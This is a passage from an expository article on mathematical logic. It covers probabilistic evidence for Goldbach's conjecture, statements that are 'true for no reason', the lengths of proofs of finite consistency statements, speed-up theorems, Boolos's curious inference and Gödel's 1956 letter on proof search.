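| 4 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^15 | Unknown | 1 in 10^(4.7 × 10^14) |

A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would most likely be a small number, and computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18. Infinitely many larger ones remain, but the probability of a counterexample shrinks quickly as the numbers grow. Added together, the probabilities for all the unchecked numbers are only about 2,000 times the probability for the first. That first probability is about 1 in a number with 470 trillion digits, and multiplying it by 2,000 removes only three or four of those digits.

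The estimates are too low mainly because a and b are not independent. If n is even and a is an odd prime, b is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Whether n is divisible by 3, 5 and other odd primes also matters. For example, even multiples of 3 have about twice as many solutions as other even numbers of similar size. In 1923 Godfrey Hardy and John Littlewood worked out the combined effect, which multiplies the estimate by at least 1.32 for every even number. For 4 × 10^18 the factor is 1.76, so the estimate rises to about 2 × 10^15.

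The model also gives a good estimate of how long a search takes. Near 10^12, about one odd number in 14 is prime, so a program that subtracts 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on from an even number should find a prime after about 14 attempts. Llorente-Saguer measured an average of 15.4. For every even number up to 10^13, one of the two primes can be 3,917 or smaller.

### Why the estimate is not a proof

The odd number 4 × 10^18 + 1 can be written as a sum of two primes in at most one way, because one of the primes must be 2. The first calculation again gives about 1.1 × 10^15 solutions, because it ignores the fact that every prime except 2 is odd.

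Hardy and Littlewood's correction accounts for this pattern and every other one that comes from divisibility by a particular prime. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would have to rule out any further pattern that could make all 10^15 or so candidates fail together for some even number. Primes do depart from the random model in other ways. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that infinitely many short ranges of numbers contain noticeably more or fewer primes than the model allows.

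### True for no reason

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 2005 that some statements are true only because the odds favour them, and that they have no proof for the same reason. His example was that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. For instance, reversing 131,072 gives 270,131, which is not a power of 5. The statement is Pi-one, since a computer can reverse the digits of any given power of 2 and check the result.

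For each number of digits d, there are on average about five ways to pair a d-digit power of 2 with a d-digit power of 5. If the digits were random, each pair would match with probability about 1 in 9 × 10^(d − 1). No pair below a billion matches, and the probabilities for all larger pairs add up to less than one in a billion.

Dyson argued that a proof that no power of 2 reverses to a power of 5 would need some regularity in the digits, and that random digits have none. If 5 is replaced by 3, there is a regularity, because reversing a number does not change the sum of its digits. The reverse of a multiple of 3 is therefore also a multiple of 3, which no power of 2 is. Powers of 5 also have regularities, such as all ending in 25 from 25 onwards, so the matching power of 2 would have to begin with 52. This does not rule out powers of 2 such as 524,288, but nobody has shown that a cleverer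 argument could not rule them all out. Dyson gave a good reason to believe the statement, but his claim that it is unprovable is a guess.

John Conway made a similar suggestion in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013). His example repeatedly multiplies a whole number by 3/2 if it is even or by 3/4 if it is odd, rounding to the nearest whole number. Starting from 4, this gives 6, 9, 7, 5 and then 4 again. Starting from 8, it gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, 51 and so on, apparently without ever returning to 8.

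"The sequence never returns to 8" is Pi-one, because a return would show up after finitely many steps. If even and odd numbers are equally common, two steps multiply the number by 3/2 × 3/4 = 9/8 on average. The sequence therefore tends to grow, and a return becomes less and less likely. Conway called such claims "probvious" (probabilistically obvious) and thought this one probably had no proof. In 1972 he had shown that rules of this general kind can simulate any computer program, so ZFC cannot settle some claims about such rules. Nobody knows whether the claim about 8 is one of them.

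Coin tosses can produce Pi-one statements that are almost certainly true but have no proof in ZFC. A million tosses give a string s of 0s and 1s. There are fewer than $2^{999{,}980}$ programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so the chance that one of them prints s is less than one in a million. The Pi-one statement "No program shorter than 999,980 bits prints s" is therefore almost certainly true. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove this for any s. If it could, a program could search through the proofs of ZFC for the first theorem of this form and print the string in it. This program would be much shorter than 999,980 bits, so the theorem would be false, and by Sigma-one completeness ZFC would also prove its negation. Gregory Chaitin, who found this argument in the 1970s, described such facts as true for no reason.

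An important difference between Goldbach's conjecture and Dyson's statement is how exact a proof has to be. For Goldbach's conjecture, the expected number of solutions is so large that a very crude estimate would be enough, as long as it showed that the number is above zero. Helfgott's proof of the three-primes theorem works this way, by showing that the primes are close enough to random, without finding a separate reason for each odd number. A proof of Dyson's statement has to exclude every single match, and there is no large total to leave room for error.

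### Does unprovability reach ordinary mathematics?

Many mathematicians think unprovability is confined to artificial statements. Number theorists have needed only the usual axioms to settle old conjectures about whole numbers, and much weaker axioms would often be enough. In 1999 Harvey Friedman conjectured that every theorem about finite objects in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, can be proved in a small fragment of PA. Every known Pi-one statement that ZFC cannot settle comes from logic. Its discoverer started with a theory's consistency, a Rosser sentence or a program, and then encoded it.

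The best-known evidence on the other side is a theorem of Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington from 1977. If every pair of numbers from 1 to N is coloured red or blue, and N is large enough, then there is a set of, say, five numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. This is a case of Ramsey's theorem, which PA proves in its finite form. Paris and Harrington added the condition that the set must have at least as many members as its smallest number, so {3, 7, 20} qualifies but {4, 7, 20} does not. The resulting statement, which covers any number of colours and groups of three or more numbers as well as pairs, is true, but PA cannot prove it.

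The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem is Pi-two, however. It is the claim that for every choice of group size, number of colours and minimum size of the set, some N is large enough. PA cannot prove it because the required N grows faster than any function that PA can prove is defined for every input. Goldbach's conjecture involves no such growth, since the primes are smaller than the given even number. The Paris–Harrington theorem shows that there is a fairly natural true statement that PA cannot prove, but the reason could not apply to Goldbach's conjecture.

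A Pi-one example is Friedman's statement about graphs, the basis of Yedidia and Aaronson's 7,910-state machine. The points of these graphs are sets of at most k fractions, and the order of the fractions alone determines whether two points are joined. Roughly, the statement is that each such graph has a finite set of points that meets three conditions. No two points in the set are joined. Every point on a certain list is either in the set or joined to a member of it. The set also contains shifted copies of some of its members, made by adding 1 to their non-negative fractions. The statement is Pi-one because an explicit formula limits the numerators and denominators, so a computer can try every possibility for a given graph.

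Friedman proved that the graph statement is true exactly if SRP is consistent. SRP is ZFC plus large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets far larger than any ZFC can prove to exist. Because SRP includes ZFC, a proof of the graph statement in ZFC would also prove in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.

Friedman aims to show that ordinary mathematics about finite objects can need such axioms. The statement looks like combinatorics and mentions neither proofs nor infinite sets. But Friedman found it by looking for a combinatorial equivalent of consistency, and nobody had needed it for another purpose. This is evidence that an unprovable Pi-one statement can look fairly natural. It is much weaker evidence about a question like Goldbach's, which mathematicians asked for its own sake.

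The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports the view that old problems are usually hard rather than unprovable. The hypothesis had been open since 1859, but its proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A long history of failed attempts is therefore poor evidence that no proof exists. However, the mathematician Maksym Radziwill told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all".

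One case is weak evidence about Goldbach's conjecture, partly because solved problems are a biased sample. A provable conjecture may eventually be solved, but if Goldbach's conjecture is true and unprovable in ZFC, it will stay open unless someone settles it with stronger axioms. The list of solved problems would therefore look much the same whether unprovable conjectures were rare or common.

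## How long is a proof that nothing goes wrong within n steps?

If a Pi-one statement is limited to cases below a fixed bound, the limited version can always be proved or refuted. Goldbach's conjecture may have no proof, but "every even number from 4 to a billion is the sum of two primes" has only bounded quantifiers, so Q proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false. The same goes for "program M is still running after n steps" and for the claim that a program does nothing forbidden in its first n steps. The remaining question is how long the proof has to be.

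### Going through every case

The obvious proof checks the cases one at a time. The published check of Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18 covers 2 × 10^18 even numbers. A formal proof that used only 100 symbols for each number would have 2 × 10^20 symbols and fill about 200 million terabytes. Each extra digit in the limit would make the proof ten times as long.

If a theory T proves that nothing ever goes wrong, it can prove that nothing goes wrong within n steps by substituting n, which adds only about as many symbols as n has digits. For example, a short proof shows that a machine that only ever moves right is still running after 10^100 steps. This assumes a compact notation for numbers, such as writing 13 as 1 + 2 × (0 + 2 × (1 + 2 × 1)) instead of as a row of thirteen S's.

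To study proofs without this shortcut, logicians start from Con(T), which T cannot prove, and limit the length of the proofs it covers. The **finite consistency statement** Con_T(n) is the claim that no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, Con_T(n) is true for every n, and T proves each of these statements separately.

*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) describes the obvious proof of Con_T(n), which lists every string of up to n symbols and shows that none is a proof of a contradiction. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, point out that the number of strings grows exponentially with n. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 strings of 100 symbols.

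### The Friedman–Pudlák bounds

The question of how long a proof of Con_T(n) must be goes back to Gödel, according to Monroe's *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026). Harvey Friedman gave the first answer in an unpublished 1979 manuscript, showing that for large n, every proof of Con_T(n) in T has at least $n^{1/4}$ symbols.

Pavel Pudlák published bounds in both directions in 1986:

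- **Lower bound.** For some ε above 0, which depends on T, every proof of Con_T(n) in T has more than $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols.
- **Upper bound.** T has a proof of Con_T(n) whose length is at most polynomial in n, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds it for large n.

The upper bound holds for theories that have finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of their own objects. Pudlák also proved it for PA and ZF, which have infinitely many axioms. These theories can therefore prove Con_T(n) without checking every string.

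In 1987 Pudlák narrowed the gap by showing that the shortest proof has at least a constant times $n/(\log n)^2$ symbols and at most a constant times n. He explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* that this lower bound is for a version of first-order logic that includes Rosser's C-rule. After proving that some number has a property, one can use this rule to call such a number c and keep using c without repeating the property, as mathematicians do when they write "let c be such a number". The rule seems to shorten some proofs, but Pudlák could not prove that it does.

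By these bounds, a proof in T with L symbols can rule out only contradictions of up to about $L (\log L)^2$ symbols, ignoring constants, which isn't much longer than the proof itself.

The results hold for sufficiently large n and don't give a figure for any particular n. Friedman (2006), in *My Forty Years on His Shoulders*, called for versions with specific numbers that relate to mathematical practice. The lower bound is also for proof length measured in symbols. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, lists finding a lower bound on the number of steps in a proof as an open problem.

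### A sentence with no short proof

The proof of the lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. The version here follows Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*. For each number m, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence D(m) that is equivalent to the following:

*D(m) has no proof in T with at most m symbols.*

We also need to know how long a proof in T must be to confirm that another proof exists. If a sentence A has a proof in T of at most m symbols, then T can also prove "A has a proof of at most m symbols" by checking the first proof line by line. The length of this second proof is at most polynomial in m. Suppose for now that it is at most m².

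If T is consistent, D(m) is true:

1. Suppose that D(m) has a proof with at most m symbols.
2. Then T proves, with at most m² symbols, that D(m) has such a proof.
3. The proof of D(m) also yields, with a few more symbols, a proof that D(m) has no such proof, because the two statements are equivalent.
4. Together these make a proof of a contradiction with about m² + m symbols, which is impossible if T is consistent.

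D(m) is a bounded claim, so T proves it, but every proof of it in T has more than m symbols. Gödel's sentence G has no proof in T of any length.

The four steps use the consistency of T only for proofs with up to about m² + m symbols, and they are elementary enough to formalize in T for all m at once. T therefore proves "if T has no contradiction with at most m² + m symbols, then D(m)". For any particular m this proof is very short, since m appears in it only as a numeral.

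Suppose T also had a proof of Con_T(m² + m) with far fewer than m symbols. Joining the two proofs would give a proof of D(m) with fewer than m symbols, which we have just ruled out. So every proof of Con_T(m² + m) has at least about m symbols. With n = m² + m, this is about √n. For example, if m is a million, a proof that T has no contradiction within a trillion symbols must have at least about a million symbols.

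The exponent depends on how much work it takes to confirm a proof of length m. In 1979 Friedman assumed it took m² and used the confirming step twice, which gave $n^{1/4}$. Using it once gives $n^{1/2}$. By 2017 Friedman thought the work was probably close to m, apart from a logarithmic factor. Less work gives a stronger bound, which is how Pudlák came so close to n.

The lower bound also gives another proof of the second incompleteness theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If T proved Con(T), it could prove each Con_T(n) in about log n symbols by substitution. For large n that is less than the lower bound of $n^{\varepsilon}$, so T can't prove Con(T).

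### Truth for short formulas

The usual way to prove that a theory is consistent is to show that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Every theorem is then true, so 0 = 1 is not a theorem. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in T's language can define truth for every sentence of that language, so this argument cannot be formalized in T for all of T's proofs. But a proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, and a formula in T's language can define truth for those. Logicians call such a formula a **partial truth definition**.

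The definition proceeds in levels. Level 0 covers formulas without connectives or quantifiers, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and each further level allows one more layer of them. For instance, "A and B" is true at level d + 1 if A and B are both true at level d.

Written like this, the definition of level d + 1 contains the definition of level d twice. Its length would at least double with every level, and the proof would again be exponentially long. We can avoid this by using level d only once, as in "every formula C that is either A or B is true at level d". Robert Solovay found a way to do the same for the other connectives and for quantifiers. The length of the definition of level n then grows roughly in proportion to n.

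T can now prove Con_T(n) as follows:

1. Each axiom of T that a proof with at most n symbols can use is true at level n.
2. The rules of logic preserve truth at level n.
3. In every proof with at most one symbol, all lines are true. The same therefore holds for proofs with at most two symbols, then three, and so on up to n.
4. 0 = 1 is not true at level n, so no proof with at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1.

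Each part takes polynomially many symbols. A program can write out the whole proof in polynomial time, according to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020). T still can't prove Con(T) in this way, because each n needs its own truth definition.

Pudlák brought the length down to a constant times n by rearranging any n-symbol proof of a contradiction so that its formulas have only about √n layers. The basic facts about truth for formulas with d layers take about d² symbols to prove, so with d = √n they take about n.

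### Short statements with enormous proofs

A short statement can contain a very large number. Chow (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, gives the example "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than $2^{1000}$ symbols". This is true because PA is consistent, and PA proves it because it is a bounded claim. But if the square-root bound already applies at this size, any PA proof of it has at least about $2^{500}$ symbols. That is more than $10^{150}$, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

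Choosing a larger n removes the doubt about whether it is large enough. Let n be a tower of 1,000 twos, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$. We can define it in a few lines, so Con_PA(n) is still a short statement. Even a small power of n, such as $n^{1/100}$, is larger than a tower of 998 twos, so nobody could write out a proof of Con_PA(n) in PA. ZFC proves Con(PA), and Con_PA(n) follows by substituting n.

Friedman found statements that do not mention proofs or consistency but have enormous proofs. One, in Friedman (1998), *length of proofs*, concerns trees, which are branching diagrams that grow from a single root. Each point has a label from 1 to 6, and the i-th tree in a list has at most i points. The statement is that, for some number n, every list of n such trees contains one that fits inside a later one with its labels and branching preserved.

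This is a true Sigma-one statement, so even Q proves it. But every proof of it in ID₁, a theory much stronger than PA, has at least 2^2^...^2 symbols, where the tower contains 1,000 twos. Slightly stronger axioms give a proof of ordinary length.

### When a weaker theory has to do the proving

Someone who trusts PA but not ZF might want a proof in PA that no ZF proof with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, PA can prove this by checking every string of at most n symbols, but the length of that proof is exponential in n. The method of partial truth definitions does not carry over, because PA cannot show that the axioms of ZF are true. Friedman thinks it plausible that no proof in PA is much shorter than the exhaustive one.

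Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, states a general conjecture:

*If T proves Con(S), then S does not have proofs of Con_T(n) of length polynomial in n.*

The basic case is T = S + Con(S), which is S with the added axiom that S is consistent. Monroe describes this case as still open.

Requiring only that T prove more than S would not be enough. For example, ZFC proves more than ZF, but Gödel showed that if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC. His argument is elementary enough for a very weak theory of arithmetic to carry out. It converts any contradiction in ZFC into one in ZF that is only polynomially longer, so ZF can prove Con_ZFC(n) with polynomially many symbols. Monroe proves a general theorem of this kind.

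Adding Con(S) to S is different, because S cannot prove "if S is consistent, then S + Con(S) is consistent". If it could, S + Con(S) would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Freund and Pakhomov found an example that comes closer to Pudlák's conjecture. It uses the "slow" consistency statement for PA, a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still cannot prove. If we add this statement to PA, the original PA has polynomial-length proofs of the enlarged theory's finite consistency statements. Freund and Pakhomov also show that their method fails for the ordinary Con(PA), so it cannot refute the conjecture.

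If the conjecture is true, short proofs in a weak theory give little assurance about a stronger one. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who accepts only a theory weaker than PA. Any proof the sceptic accepts would rule out only contradictions in PA much shorter than the proof itself, so the sceptic could still think it worthwhile to search for a longer contradiction.

Pudlák's conjecture will be hard to prove because it implies that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Suppose P = NP. Then a fast program could check whether a given theory has a contradiction with at most n symbols. Let S be a theory whose axioms include the true statement that this program works correctly. For any consistent T, S could prove Con_T(n) in polynomially many symbols by recording the program's run. This would include theories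 T that prove Con(S), so the conjecture would be false.

P versus NP was still unsolved at the end of November 2026, as The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) reported. That month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an analogous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about algebraic circuits, which use only constants, addition and multiplication. Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers have considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

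## How much do stronger axioms shorten proofs?

ZFC has a short proof that PA contains no derivation of a contradiction shorter than a tower of 1,000 twos, but any proof of this in PA is too long to write out. In 1936 Gödel claimed that stronger axioms shorten infinitely many proofs in this way, and that no computable function bounds how much shorter they become.

Gödel compared the lengths of proofs in successive orders of arithmetic. First-order arithmetic (PA) has variables for whole numbers, second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of whole numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. He claimed that, for any computable function g, each order has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof in that order is longer than g(n), where n is the length of the theorem's shortest proof in the next order. For example, g(n) could be a tower of n twos.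 *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) quotes a translation in which Gödel wrote that moving up an order shortens these proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

Gödel measured the length of a proof in steps (lines) and, as Buss points out, never gave a proof of the claim. Andrzej Mostowski proved it for length in symbols in 1952, as did Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (1971). Rohit Parikh in 1973 and Jan Krajíček in 1989 proved it for steps, but only for languages in which every operation takes a single input, so addition and multiplication must appear as relations. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps in the usual language, with + and × as operations.

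### The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski argument

Let T be a theory containing Q, and let A be a statement that T does not prove. T + A is T with A as an extra axiom. The theorem is that no computable function f has the following property:

*Every theorem of T that has a proof of n symbols in T + A has a proof of at most f(n) symbols in T.*

Suppose that there were such an f. We can assume that f never decreases, since we could replace f(n) by the largest of f(0), f(1), …, f(n). A program could then decide whether any given statement B follows from T + not-A:

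1. T + not-A proves B exactly when T proves "A or B". If T + not-A proves B, then T proves "if not-A, then B", which is equivalent to "A or B". In the other direction, "A or B" and not-A together give B.
2. T + A has a very short proof of "A or B". It starts with the axiom A and then weakens it to "A or B". Let s be the number of symbols in this proof, which we can count once we know A and B.
3. So if T proves "A or B" at all, it has a proof with at most f(s) symbols.
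4. The program computes f(s) and runs the proof checker on every string of at most f(s) symbols. If it finds a proof of "A or B" in T, then T + not-A proves B. Otherwise T + not-A does not prove B.

But no program can decide what T + not-A proves. This theory contains Q, and it is consistent because T does not prove A. If a program could decide what it proves, we could solve the task from Aaronson's version of Rosser's theorem: given a program M, accept if M accepts, reject if M rejects, and halt in every case. We would accept if T + not-A proves "M accepts" and reject if it doesn't. For the same reasons as in that proof, the answer would be right whenever M accepts or rejects. Since the task is impossible, f does not exist.

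The theorem already applies to Pi-one statements. If A and B are Pi-one, then so is "A or B", because it is equivalent to "for every n and m, A(n) or B(m)". The argument works using only Pi-one statements B if we replace "M accepts" with "M never accepts". For example, if T is PA and A is Con(PA), then infinitely many Pi-one theorems of PA each have a proof of some length k in PA + Con(PA), but no proof in PA as short as a tower of k twos.

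These theorems are peculiar, though, because the short proof of "A or B" uses only A and gives no information about B. The argument also doesn't identify any particular B for which the proof in T is long. Pudlák shows that finite consistency statements are explicit examples when the added axiom is Con(T), but only for speed-ups by functions that T proves are defined for every input.

### Shorter proofs of the same theorems

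A stronger theory can shorten proofs even if it proves nothing new in the original language. For example, NBG has the same theorems about sets as ZFC, but also has variables for classes, collections that may be too large to be sets. Both theories can prove that no ZFC proof with at most N symbols ends in a contradiction, where N is a tower of n twos. Pudlák reports that NBG can prove this in at most a constant times n² symbols. The shortest proof of it in ZFC has at least $N^{\varepsilon}$ symbols, for some fixed ε above 0.

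This speed-up is enormous, but it has a computable limit. For a given n, a program can list every NBG proof with at most n symbols that ends in a statement about sets, then search for a ZFC proof of each statement. Every search succeeds because ZFC proves all these statements, and the longest proof found gives a limit. Robert Solovay worked out a much more useful limit in 1990, a tower of twos whose height is at most a constant times √n.

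For T + A, some of the searches would never end, because T does not prove A. No program can identify all of these searches in advance. T + A proves "A or B" for every B, and a program that could tell when T proves "A or B" could also decide what T + not-A proves, which no program can do. *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* (2014) covers two fragments of PA that allow different amounts of induction, where no program can decide which theorems of the stronger fragment the weaker one also proves.

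It can also be much quicker to prove that a proof exists than to write it out. Parikh found examples of this for PA in 1971. A simple one is the statement "T proves Con_T(n)", for which T has a short proof even when n is enormous:

*If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con_T(n). If T is consistent, then T can prove Con_T(n) by checking every string of at most n symbols.*

The proof of Con_T(n) in T may still be too long for anyone to write. T has no short proof of the step from "Con_T(n) has a proof" to Con_T(n) itself, because such a proof would complete a short proof of Con_T(n). Someone reasoning outside T who already believes that T is consistent can accept Con_T(n) immediately, without first showing that it has a proof in T.

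### Why steps and symbols give different theorems

The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski argument does not work when proof length is measured in steps. Its last stage involves checking every string up to a certain length, which is possible because there are only finitely many. But there are infinitely many proofs with at most ten steps, since each step can be a formula of any length.

Counting steps also makes the result depend heavily on the choice of axioms. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* gives a strange list of axioms for PA, based on a method of William Craig. Whenever k is the code of an ordinary PA proof of B, the list contains the axiom "B and k = k". A computer can recognise these axioms by decoding k and checking the proof. Every theorem of PA follows from one of these axioms in a fixed number of steps, because we only need to drop "k = k". The proofs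 are no shorter in symbols, since k appears in the axiom as a row of S's.

To exclude such tricks, theorems about the number of steps in a proof require the axioms and rules to come from finitely many patterns. One pattern is "if P, then (if Q, then P)", where P and Q can be any formulas. Induction is another, so the usual axioms of PA meet the requirement.

Parikh's result about the number of steps in a proof uses a version of PA in which the only symbols for building numbers are 0 and S. He showed that if PA can prove each of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on in at most k steps, for some fixed k, then PA also proves "for every n, P(n)". His argument uses outlines of proofs, which record the rule that justifies each line and the earlier lines it uses, but leave out the formulas. Only finitely many outlines have at most k steps. Whether an outline can be filled in to give a proof of P(n) depends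 on equations about adding numbers of S's. Presburger's arithmetic settles every statement of that kind, so PA can prove that for every n at least one outline works. The formulas in these proofs also have limited complexity, and PA can prove that theorems with such proofs are true. PA therefore proves that P(n) holds for every n.

Second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA), so it can prove each statement Con_PA(n) by substituting n, using the same fixed number of steps every time. No fixed number of steps is enough for all of them in PA, because PA would then prove Con(PA), which is impossible.

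With + and × as operations there are many more ways to write numbers, and Parikh's method no longer applies. Buss did not find a way to make consistency statements work in this setting, and instead used statements that assert that they have no short proofs. The result is stronger than Gödel's claim. For each order of arithmetic, there are Pi-one statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that:

- the given order proves all of them;
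- for some fixed k, the next order proves each of them in at most k steps;
- no fixed number of steps is enough to prove all of them in the given order.

Buss used the theorem about polynomial equations to put the statements into Pi-one form and to keep the number of steps in the stronger system constant. The 1994 paper contains a second proof, which avoids self-reference.

By Buss's theorem, no function limits the speed-up, not even one that no computer can compute. Each φ has a proof of at most k steps in the stronger system. If a function f limited the speed-up, each φ would therefore have a proof in the weaker system with no more steps than the largest of f(0), f(1), …, f(k). But some φ needs more steps than this fixed number.

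This cannot happen when we count symbols. The stronger system has only finitely many proofs with at most k symbols, so they prove only finitely many theorems. If we take the weaker system's shortest proof of each of these theorems that it can prove, the length of the longest one is the limit for k. By the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem, this limit may not be computable.

The number of symbols in a proof is a better guide than the number of steps to whether anyone can check it, because a proof checker has to read every symbol. A ten-step proof can't be checked in practice if one of its lines is too long to fit on any disk.

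### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of speed-up small enough to write on a postcard. It has five premises, which Ketland sets out as follows, with s for "the next number after":

1. For every n, f(n, 1) = s1.
2. For every x, f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x).
3. For every n and x, f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)).
4. 1 has property D.
5. For every x, if x has property D, then sx has property D.

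The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D, where 5 is short for ssss1.

For positive whole numbers, the first three premises define a function f that grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is $2^x$, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. f(4, 3) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. f(5, 3) equals f(4, 4), and f(5, 5) is far larger.

The conclusion follows from the premises in ordinary first-order logic. The obvious proof starts from the fact that 1 has property D and applies premise 5 until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos estimated that every proof in a standard textbook system of first-order logic has at least f(4, 4) symbols. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of about f(5, 5) steps for systems that do not allow proofs to use general lemmas.

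In second-order logic, which can also refer to sets, the whole proof fits on less than a page. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains sx whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of all things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive. The proof then goes like this:

1. For every x in N, f(1, x) is in N. This holds for x = 1 because f(1, 1) = s1. If f(1, x) is in N, then so is ssf(1, x), which equals f(1, sx).
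2. Suppose that for some n, f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. Then the same is true of sn. First, f(sn, 1) = s1, which is in N. If f(sn, x) is in N, then so is f(n, f(sn, x)), which equals f(sn, sx).
3. So f(n, x) is in N for all n and x in N. In particular, f(5, 5) is in N.
4. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set. Everything in N belongs to it, so f(5, 5) has property D.

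The proof needs the comprehension axioms of second-order logic, by which every property we can express defines a set. The conclusion doesn't mention sets and follows without these axioms, but nobody could write out a proof that avoids sets. People readily see that the inference is valid, and Boolos took this as evidence that they do not reason by constructing first-order proofs.

Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, broke the second-order proof into fourteen lemmas that a proof checker quickly verified. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave the problem to automated theorem provers for higher-order logic. The provers could not solve it unaided, but several found the lemmas and a short proof by themselves when given two definitions, one of them for an inductive set. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*,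 explain that such provers generally do not introduce the necessary definitions on their own.

Ketland also looked for more everyday examples. If 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, then at least two share a house. With sets and numbers, this takes a few lines to prove. Ketland estimated that a proof without them would probably have more than 10^8 symbols. That is only a guess, since proving that no shorter proof exists is much harder. Still, the example shows that an obvious fact can have a tedious proof in a system with few resources.

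### What a demand for a proof has to specify

PA can prove that it has no contradiction of length less than a tower of 1,000 twos, but every such proof has more than a trillion symbols. If Con(PA) is added as an axiom, there is a short proof. Whether a statement can be proved therefore depends on the theory and the maximum length allowed. Failure to find a proof within that length could mean that the axioms are too weak to give a short one, even though the statement is true and follows from them. Adding axioms can fix this, provided there are good reasons to trust them.

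Speed-up also limits what we could learn from a proof that some statement has no short proof. Pudlák imagines someone showing that P ≠ NP has no proof of practical length in ZF. P ≠ NP might still have a short proof in ZF + Con(ZF), and most people who trust ZF would accept the extra axiom, so the result might not explain why nobody has proved P ≠ NP. Pudlák calls the speed-up theorems "rather disturbing" for this reason.

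None of these theorems shows that a typical claim has only enormous proofs, or that new axioms would help with it. They guarantee infinitely many examples, but these could be very rare among the statements people care about. Most of the examples, such as statements of the form "A or B", consistency statements and statements about their own proofs, come from logicians who were looking for them. Pudlák wrote in 1998 that lower bounds on proof length were available only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. Friedman's statement about labelled trees is a partial exception, though he was also looking for such a statement. The speed-up theorems alone give no reason to expect that the shortest proof of a claim someone wants to prove for practical reasons will be too long.

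## How hard is it to find a proof of bounded length?

A proof that is short enough to check can still be hard to find. Trying every string of up to n symbols will find any proof of that length, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. In 1956 Gödel asked how much faster than this exhaustive search a machine could be, which was an early form of the P versus NP question.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

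In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) considered a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic and a number n, and decides whether F has a proof with n symbols. Let φ(n) be the largest number of steps the machine needs for any formula, given n. Gödel asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

Gödel stated without proof that φ(n) is at least kn, for some constant k. If φ(n) grew no faster than kn or even kn², machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms".

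For example, we could use the machine on Goldbach's conjecture. NBG is a version of set theory with finitely many axioms, so we can write "if the axioms hold, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" as a single formula, and "if the axioms hold, then it is false" as another. We would choose a large n, such as a billion, and ask whether either formula has a proof of up to n symbols. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about $10^{1.3 \text{ billion}}$ strings to try. A machine that needed only n² steps would finish in 10^18 steps, which the fastest supercomputers can do in about a second. Gödel wrote that if the machine found no proof either way, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem, because any proof would be too long for a person to find.

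Gödel's machine would be consistent with the undecidability of first-order logic, because it would only decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. No program can decide, for every formula, whether it has a proof at all. If the machine found no proof, we could double n and run it again, but we wouldn't know when to stop, because no computable function of the formula bounds the length of its shortest proof. A negative result would also apply only to the chosen axioms, since stronger axioms may allow a much shorter proof.

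Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows this slowly, for two reasons. First, adapting the proof of undecidability seemed to give a lower bound of only kn. Second, if N is the number of strings to try, log N is proportional to n, so kn or kn² steps would reduce the search from N steps to about log N or (log N)². Mathematicians already knew of reductions that large in other problems.

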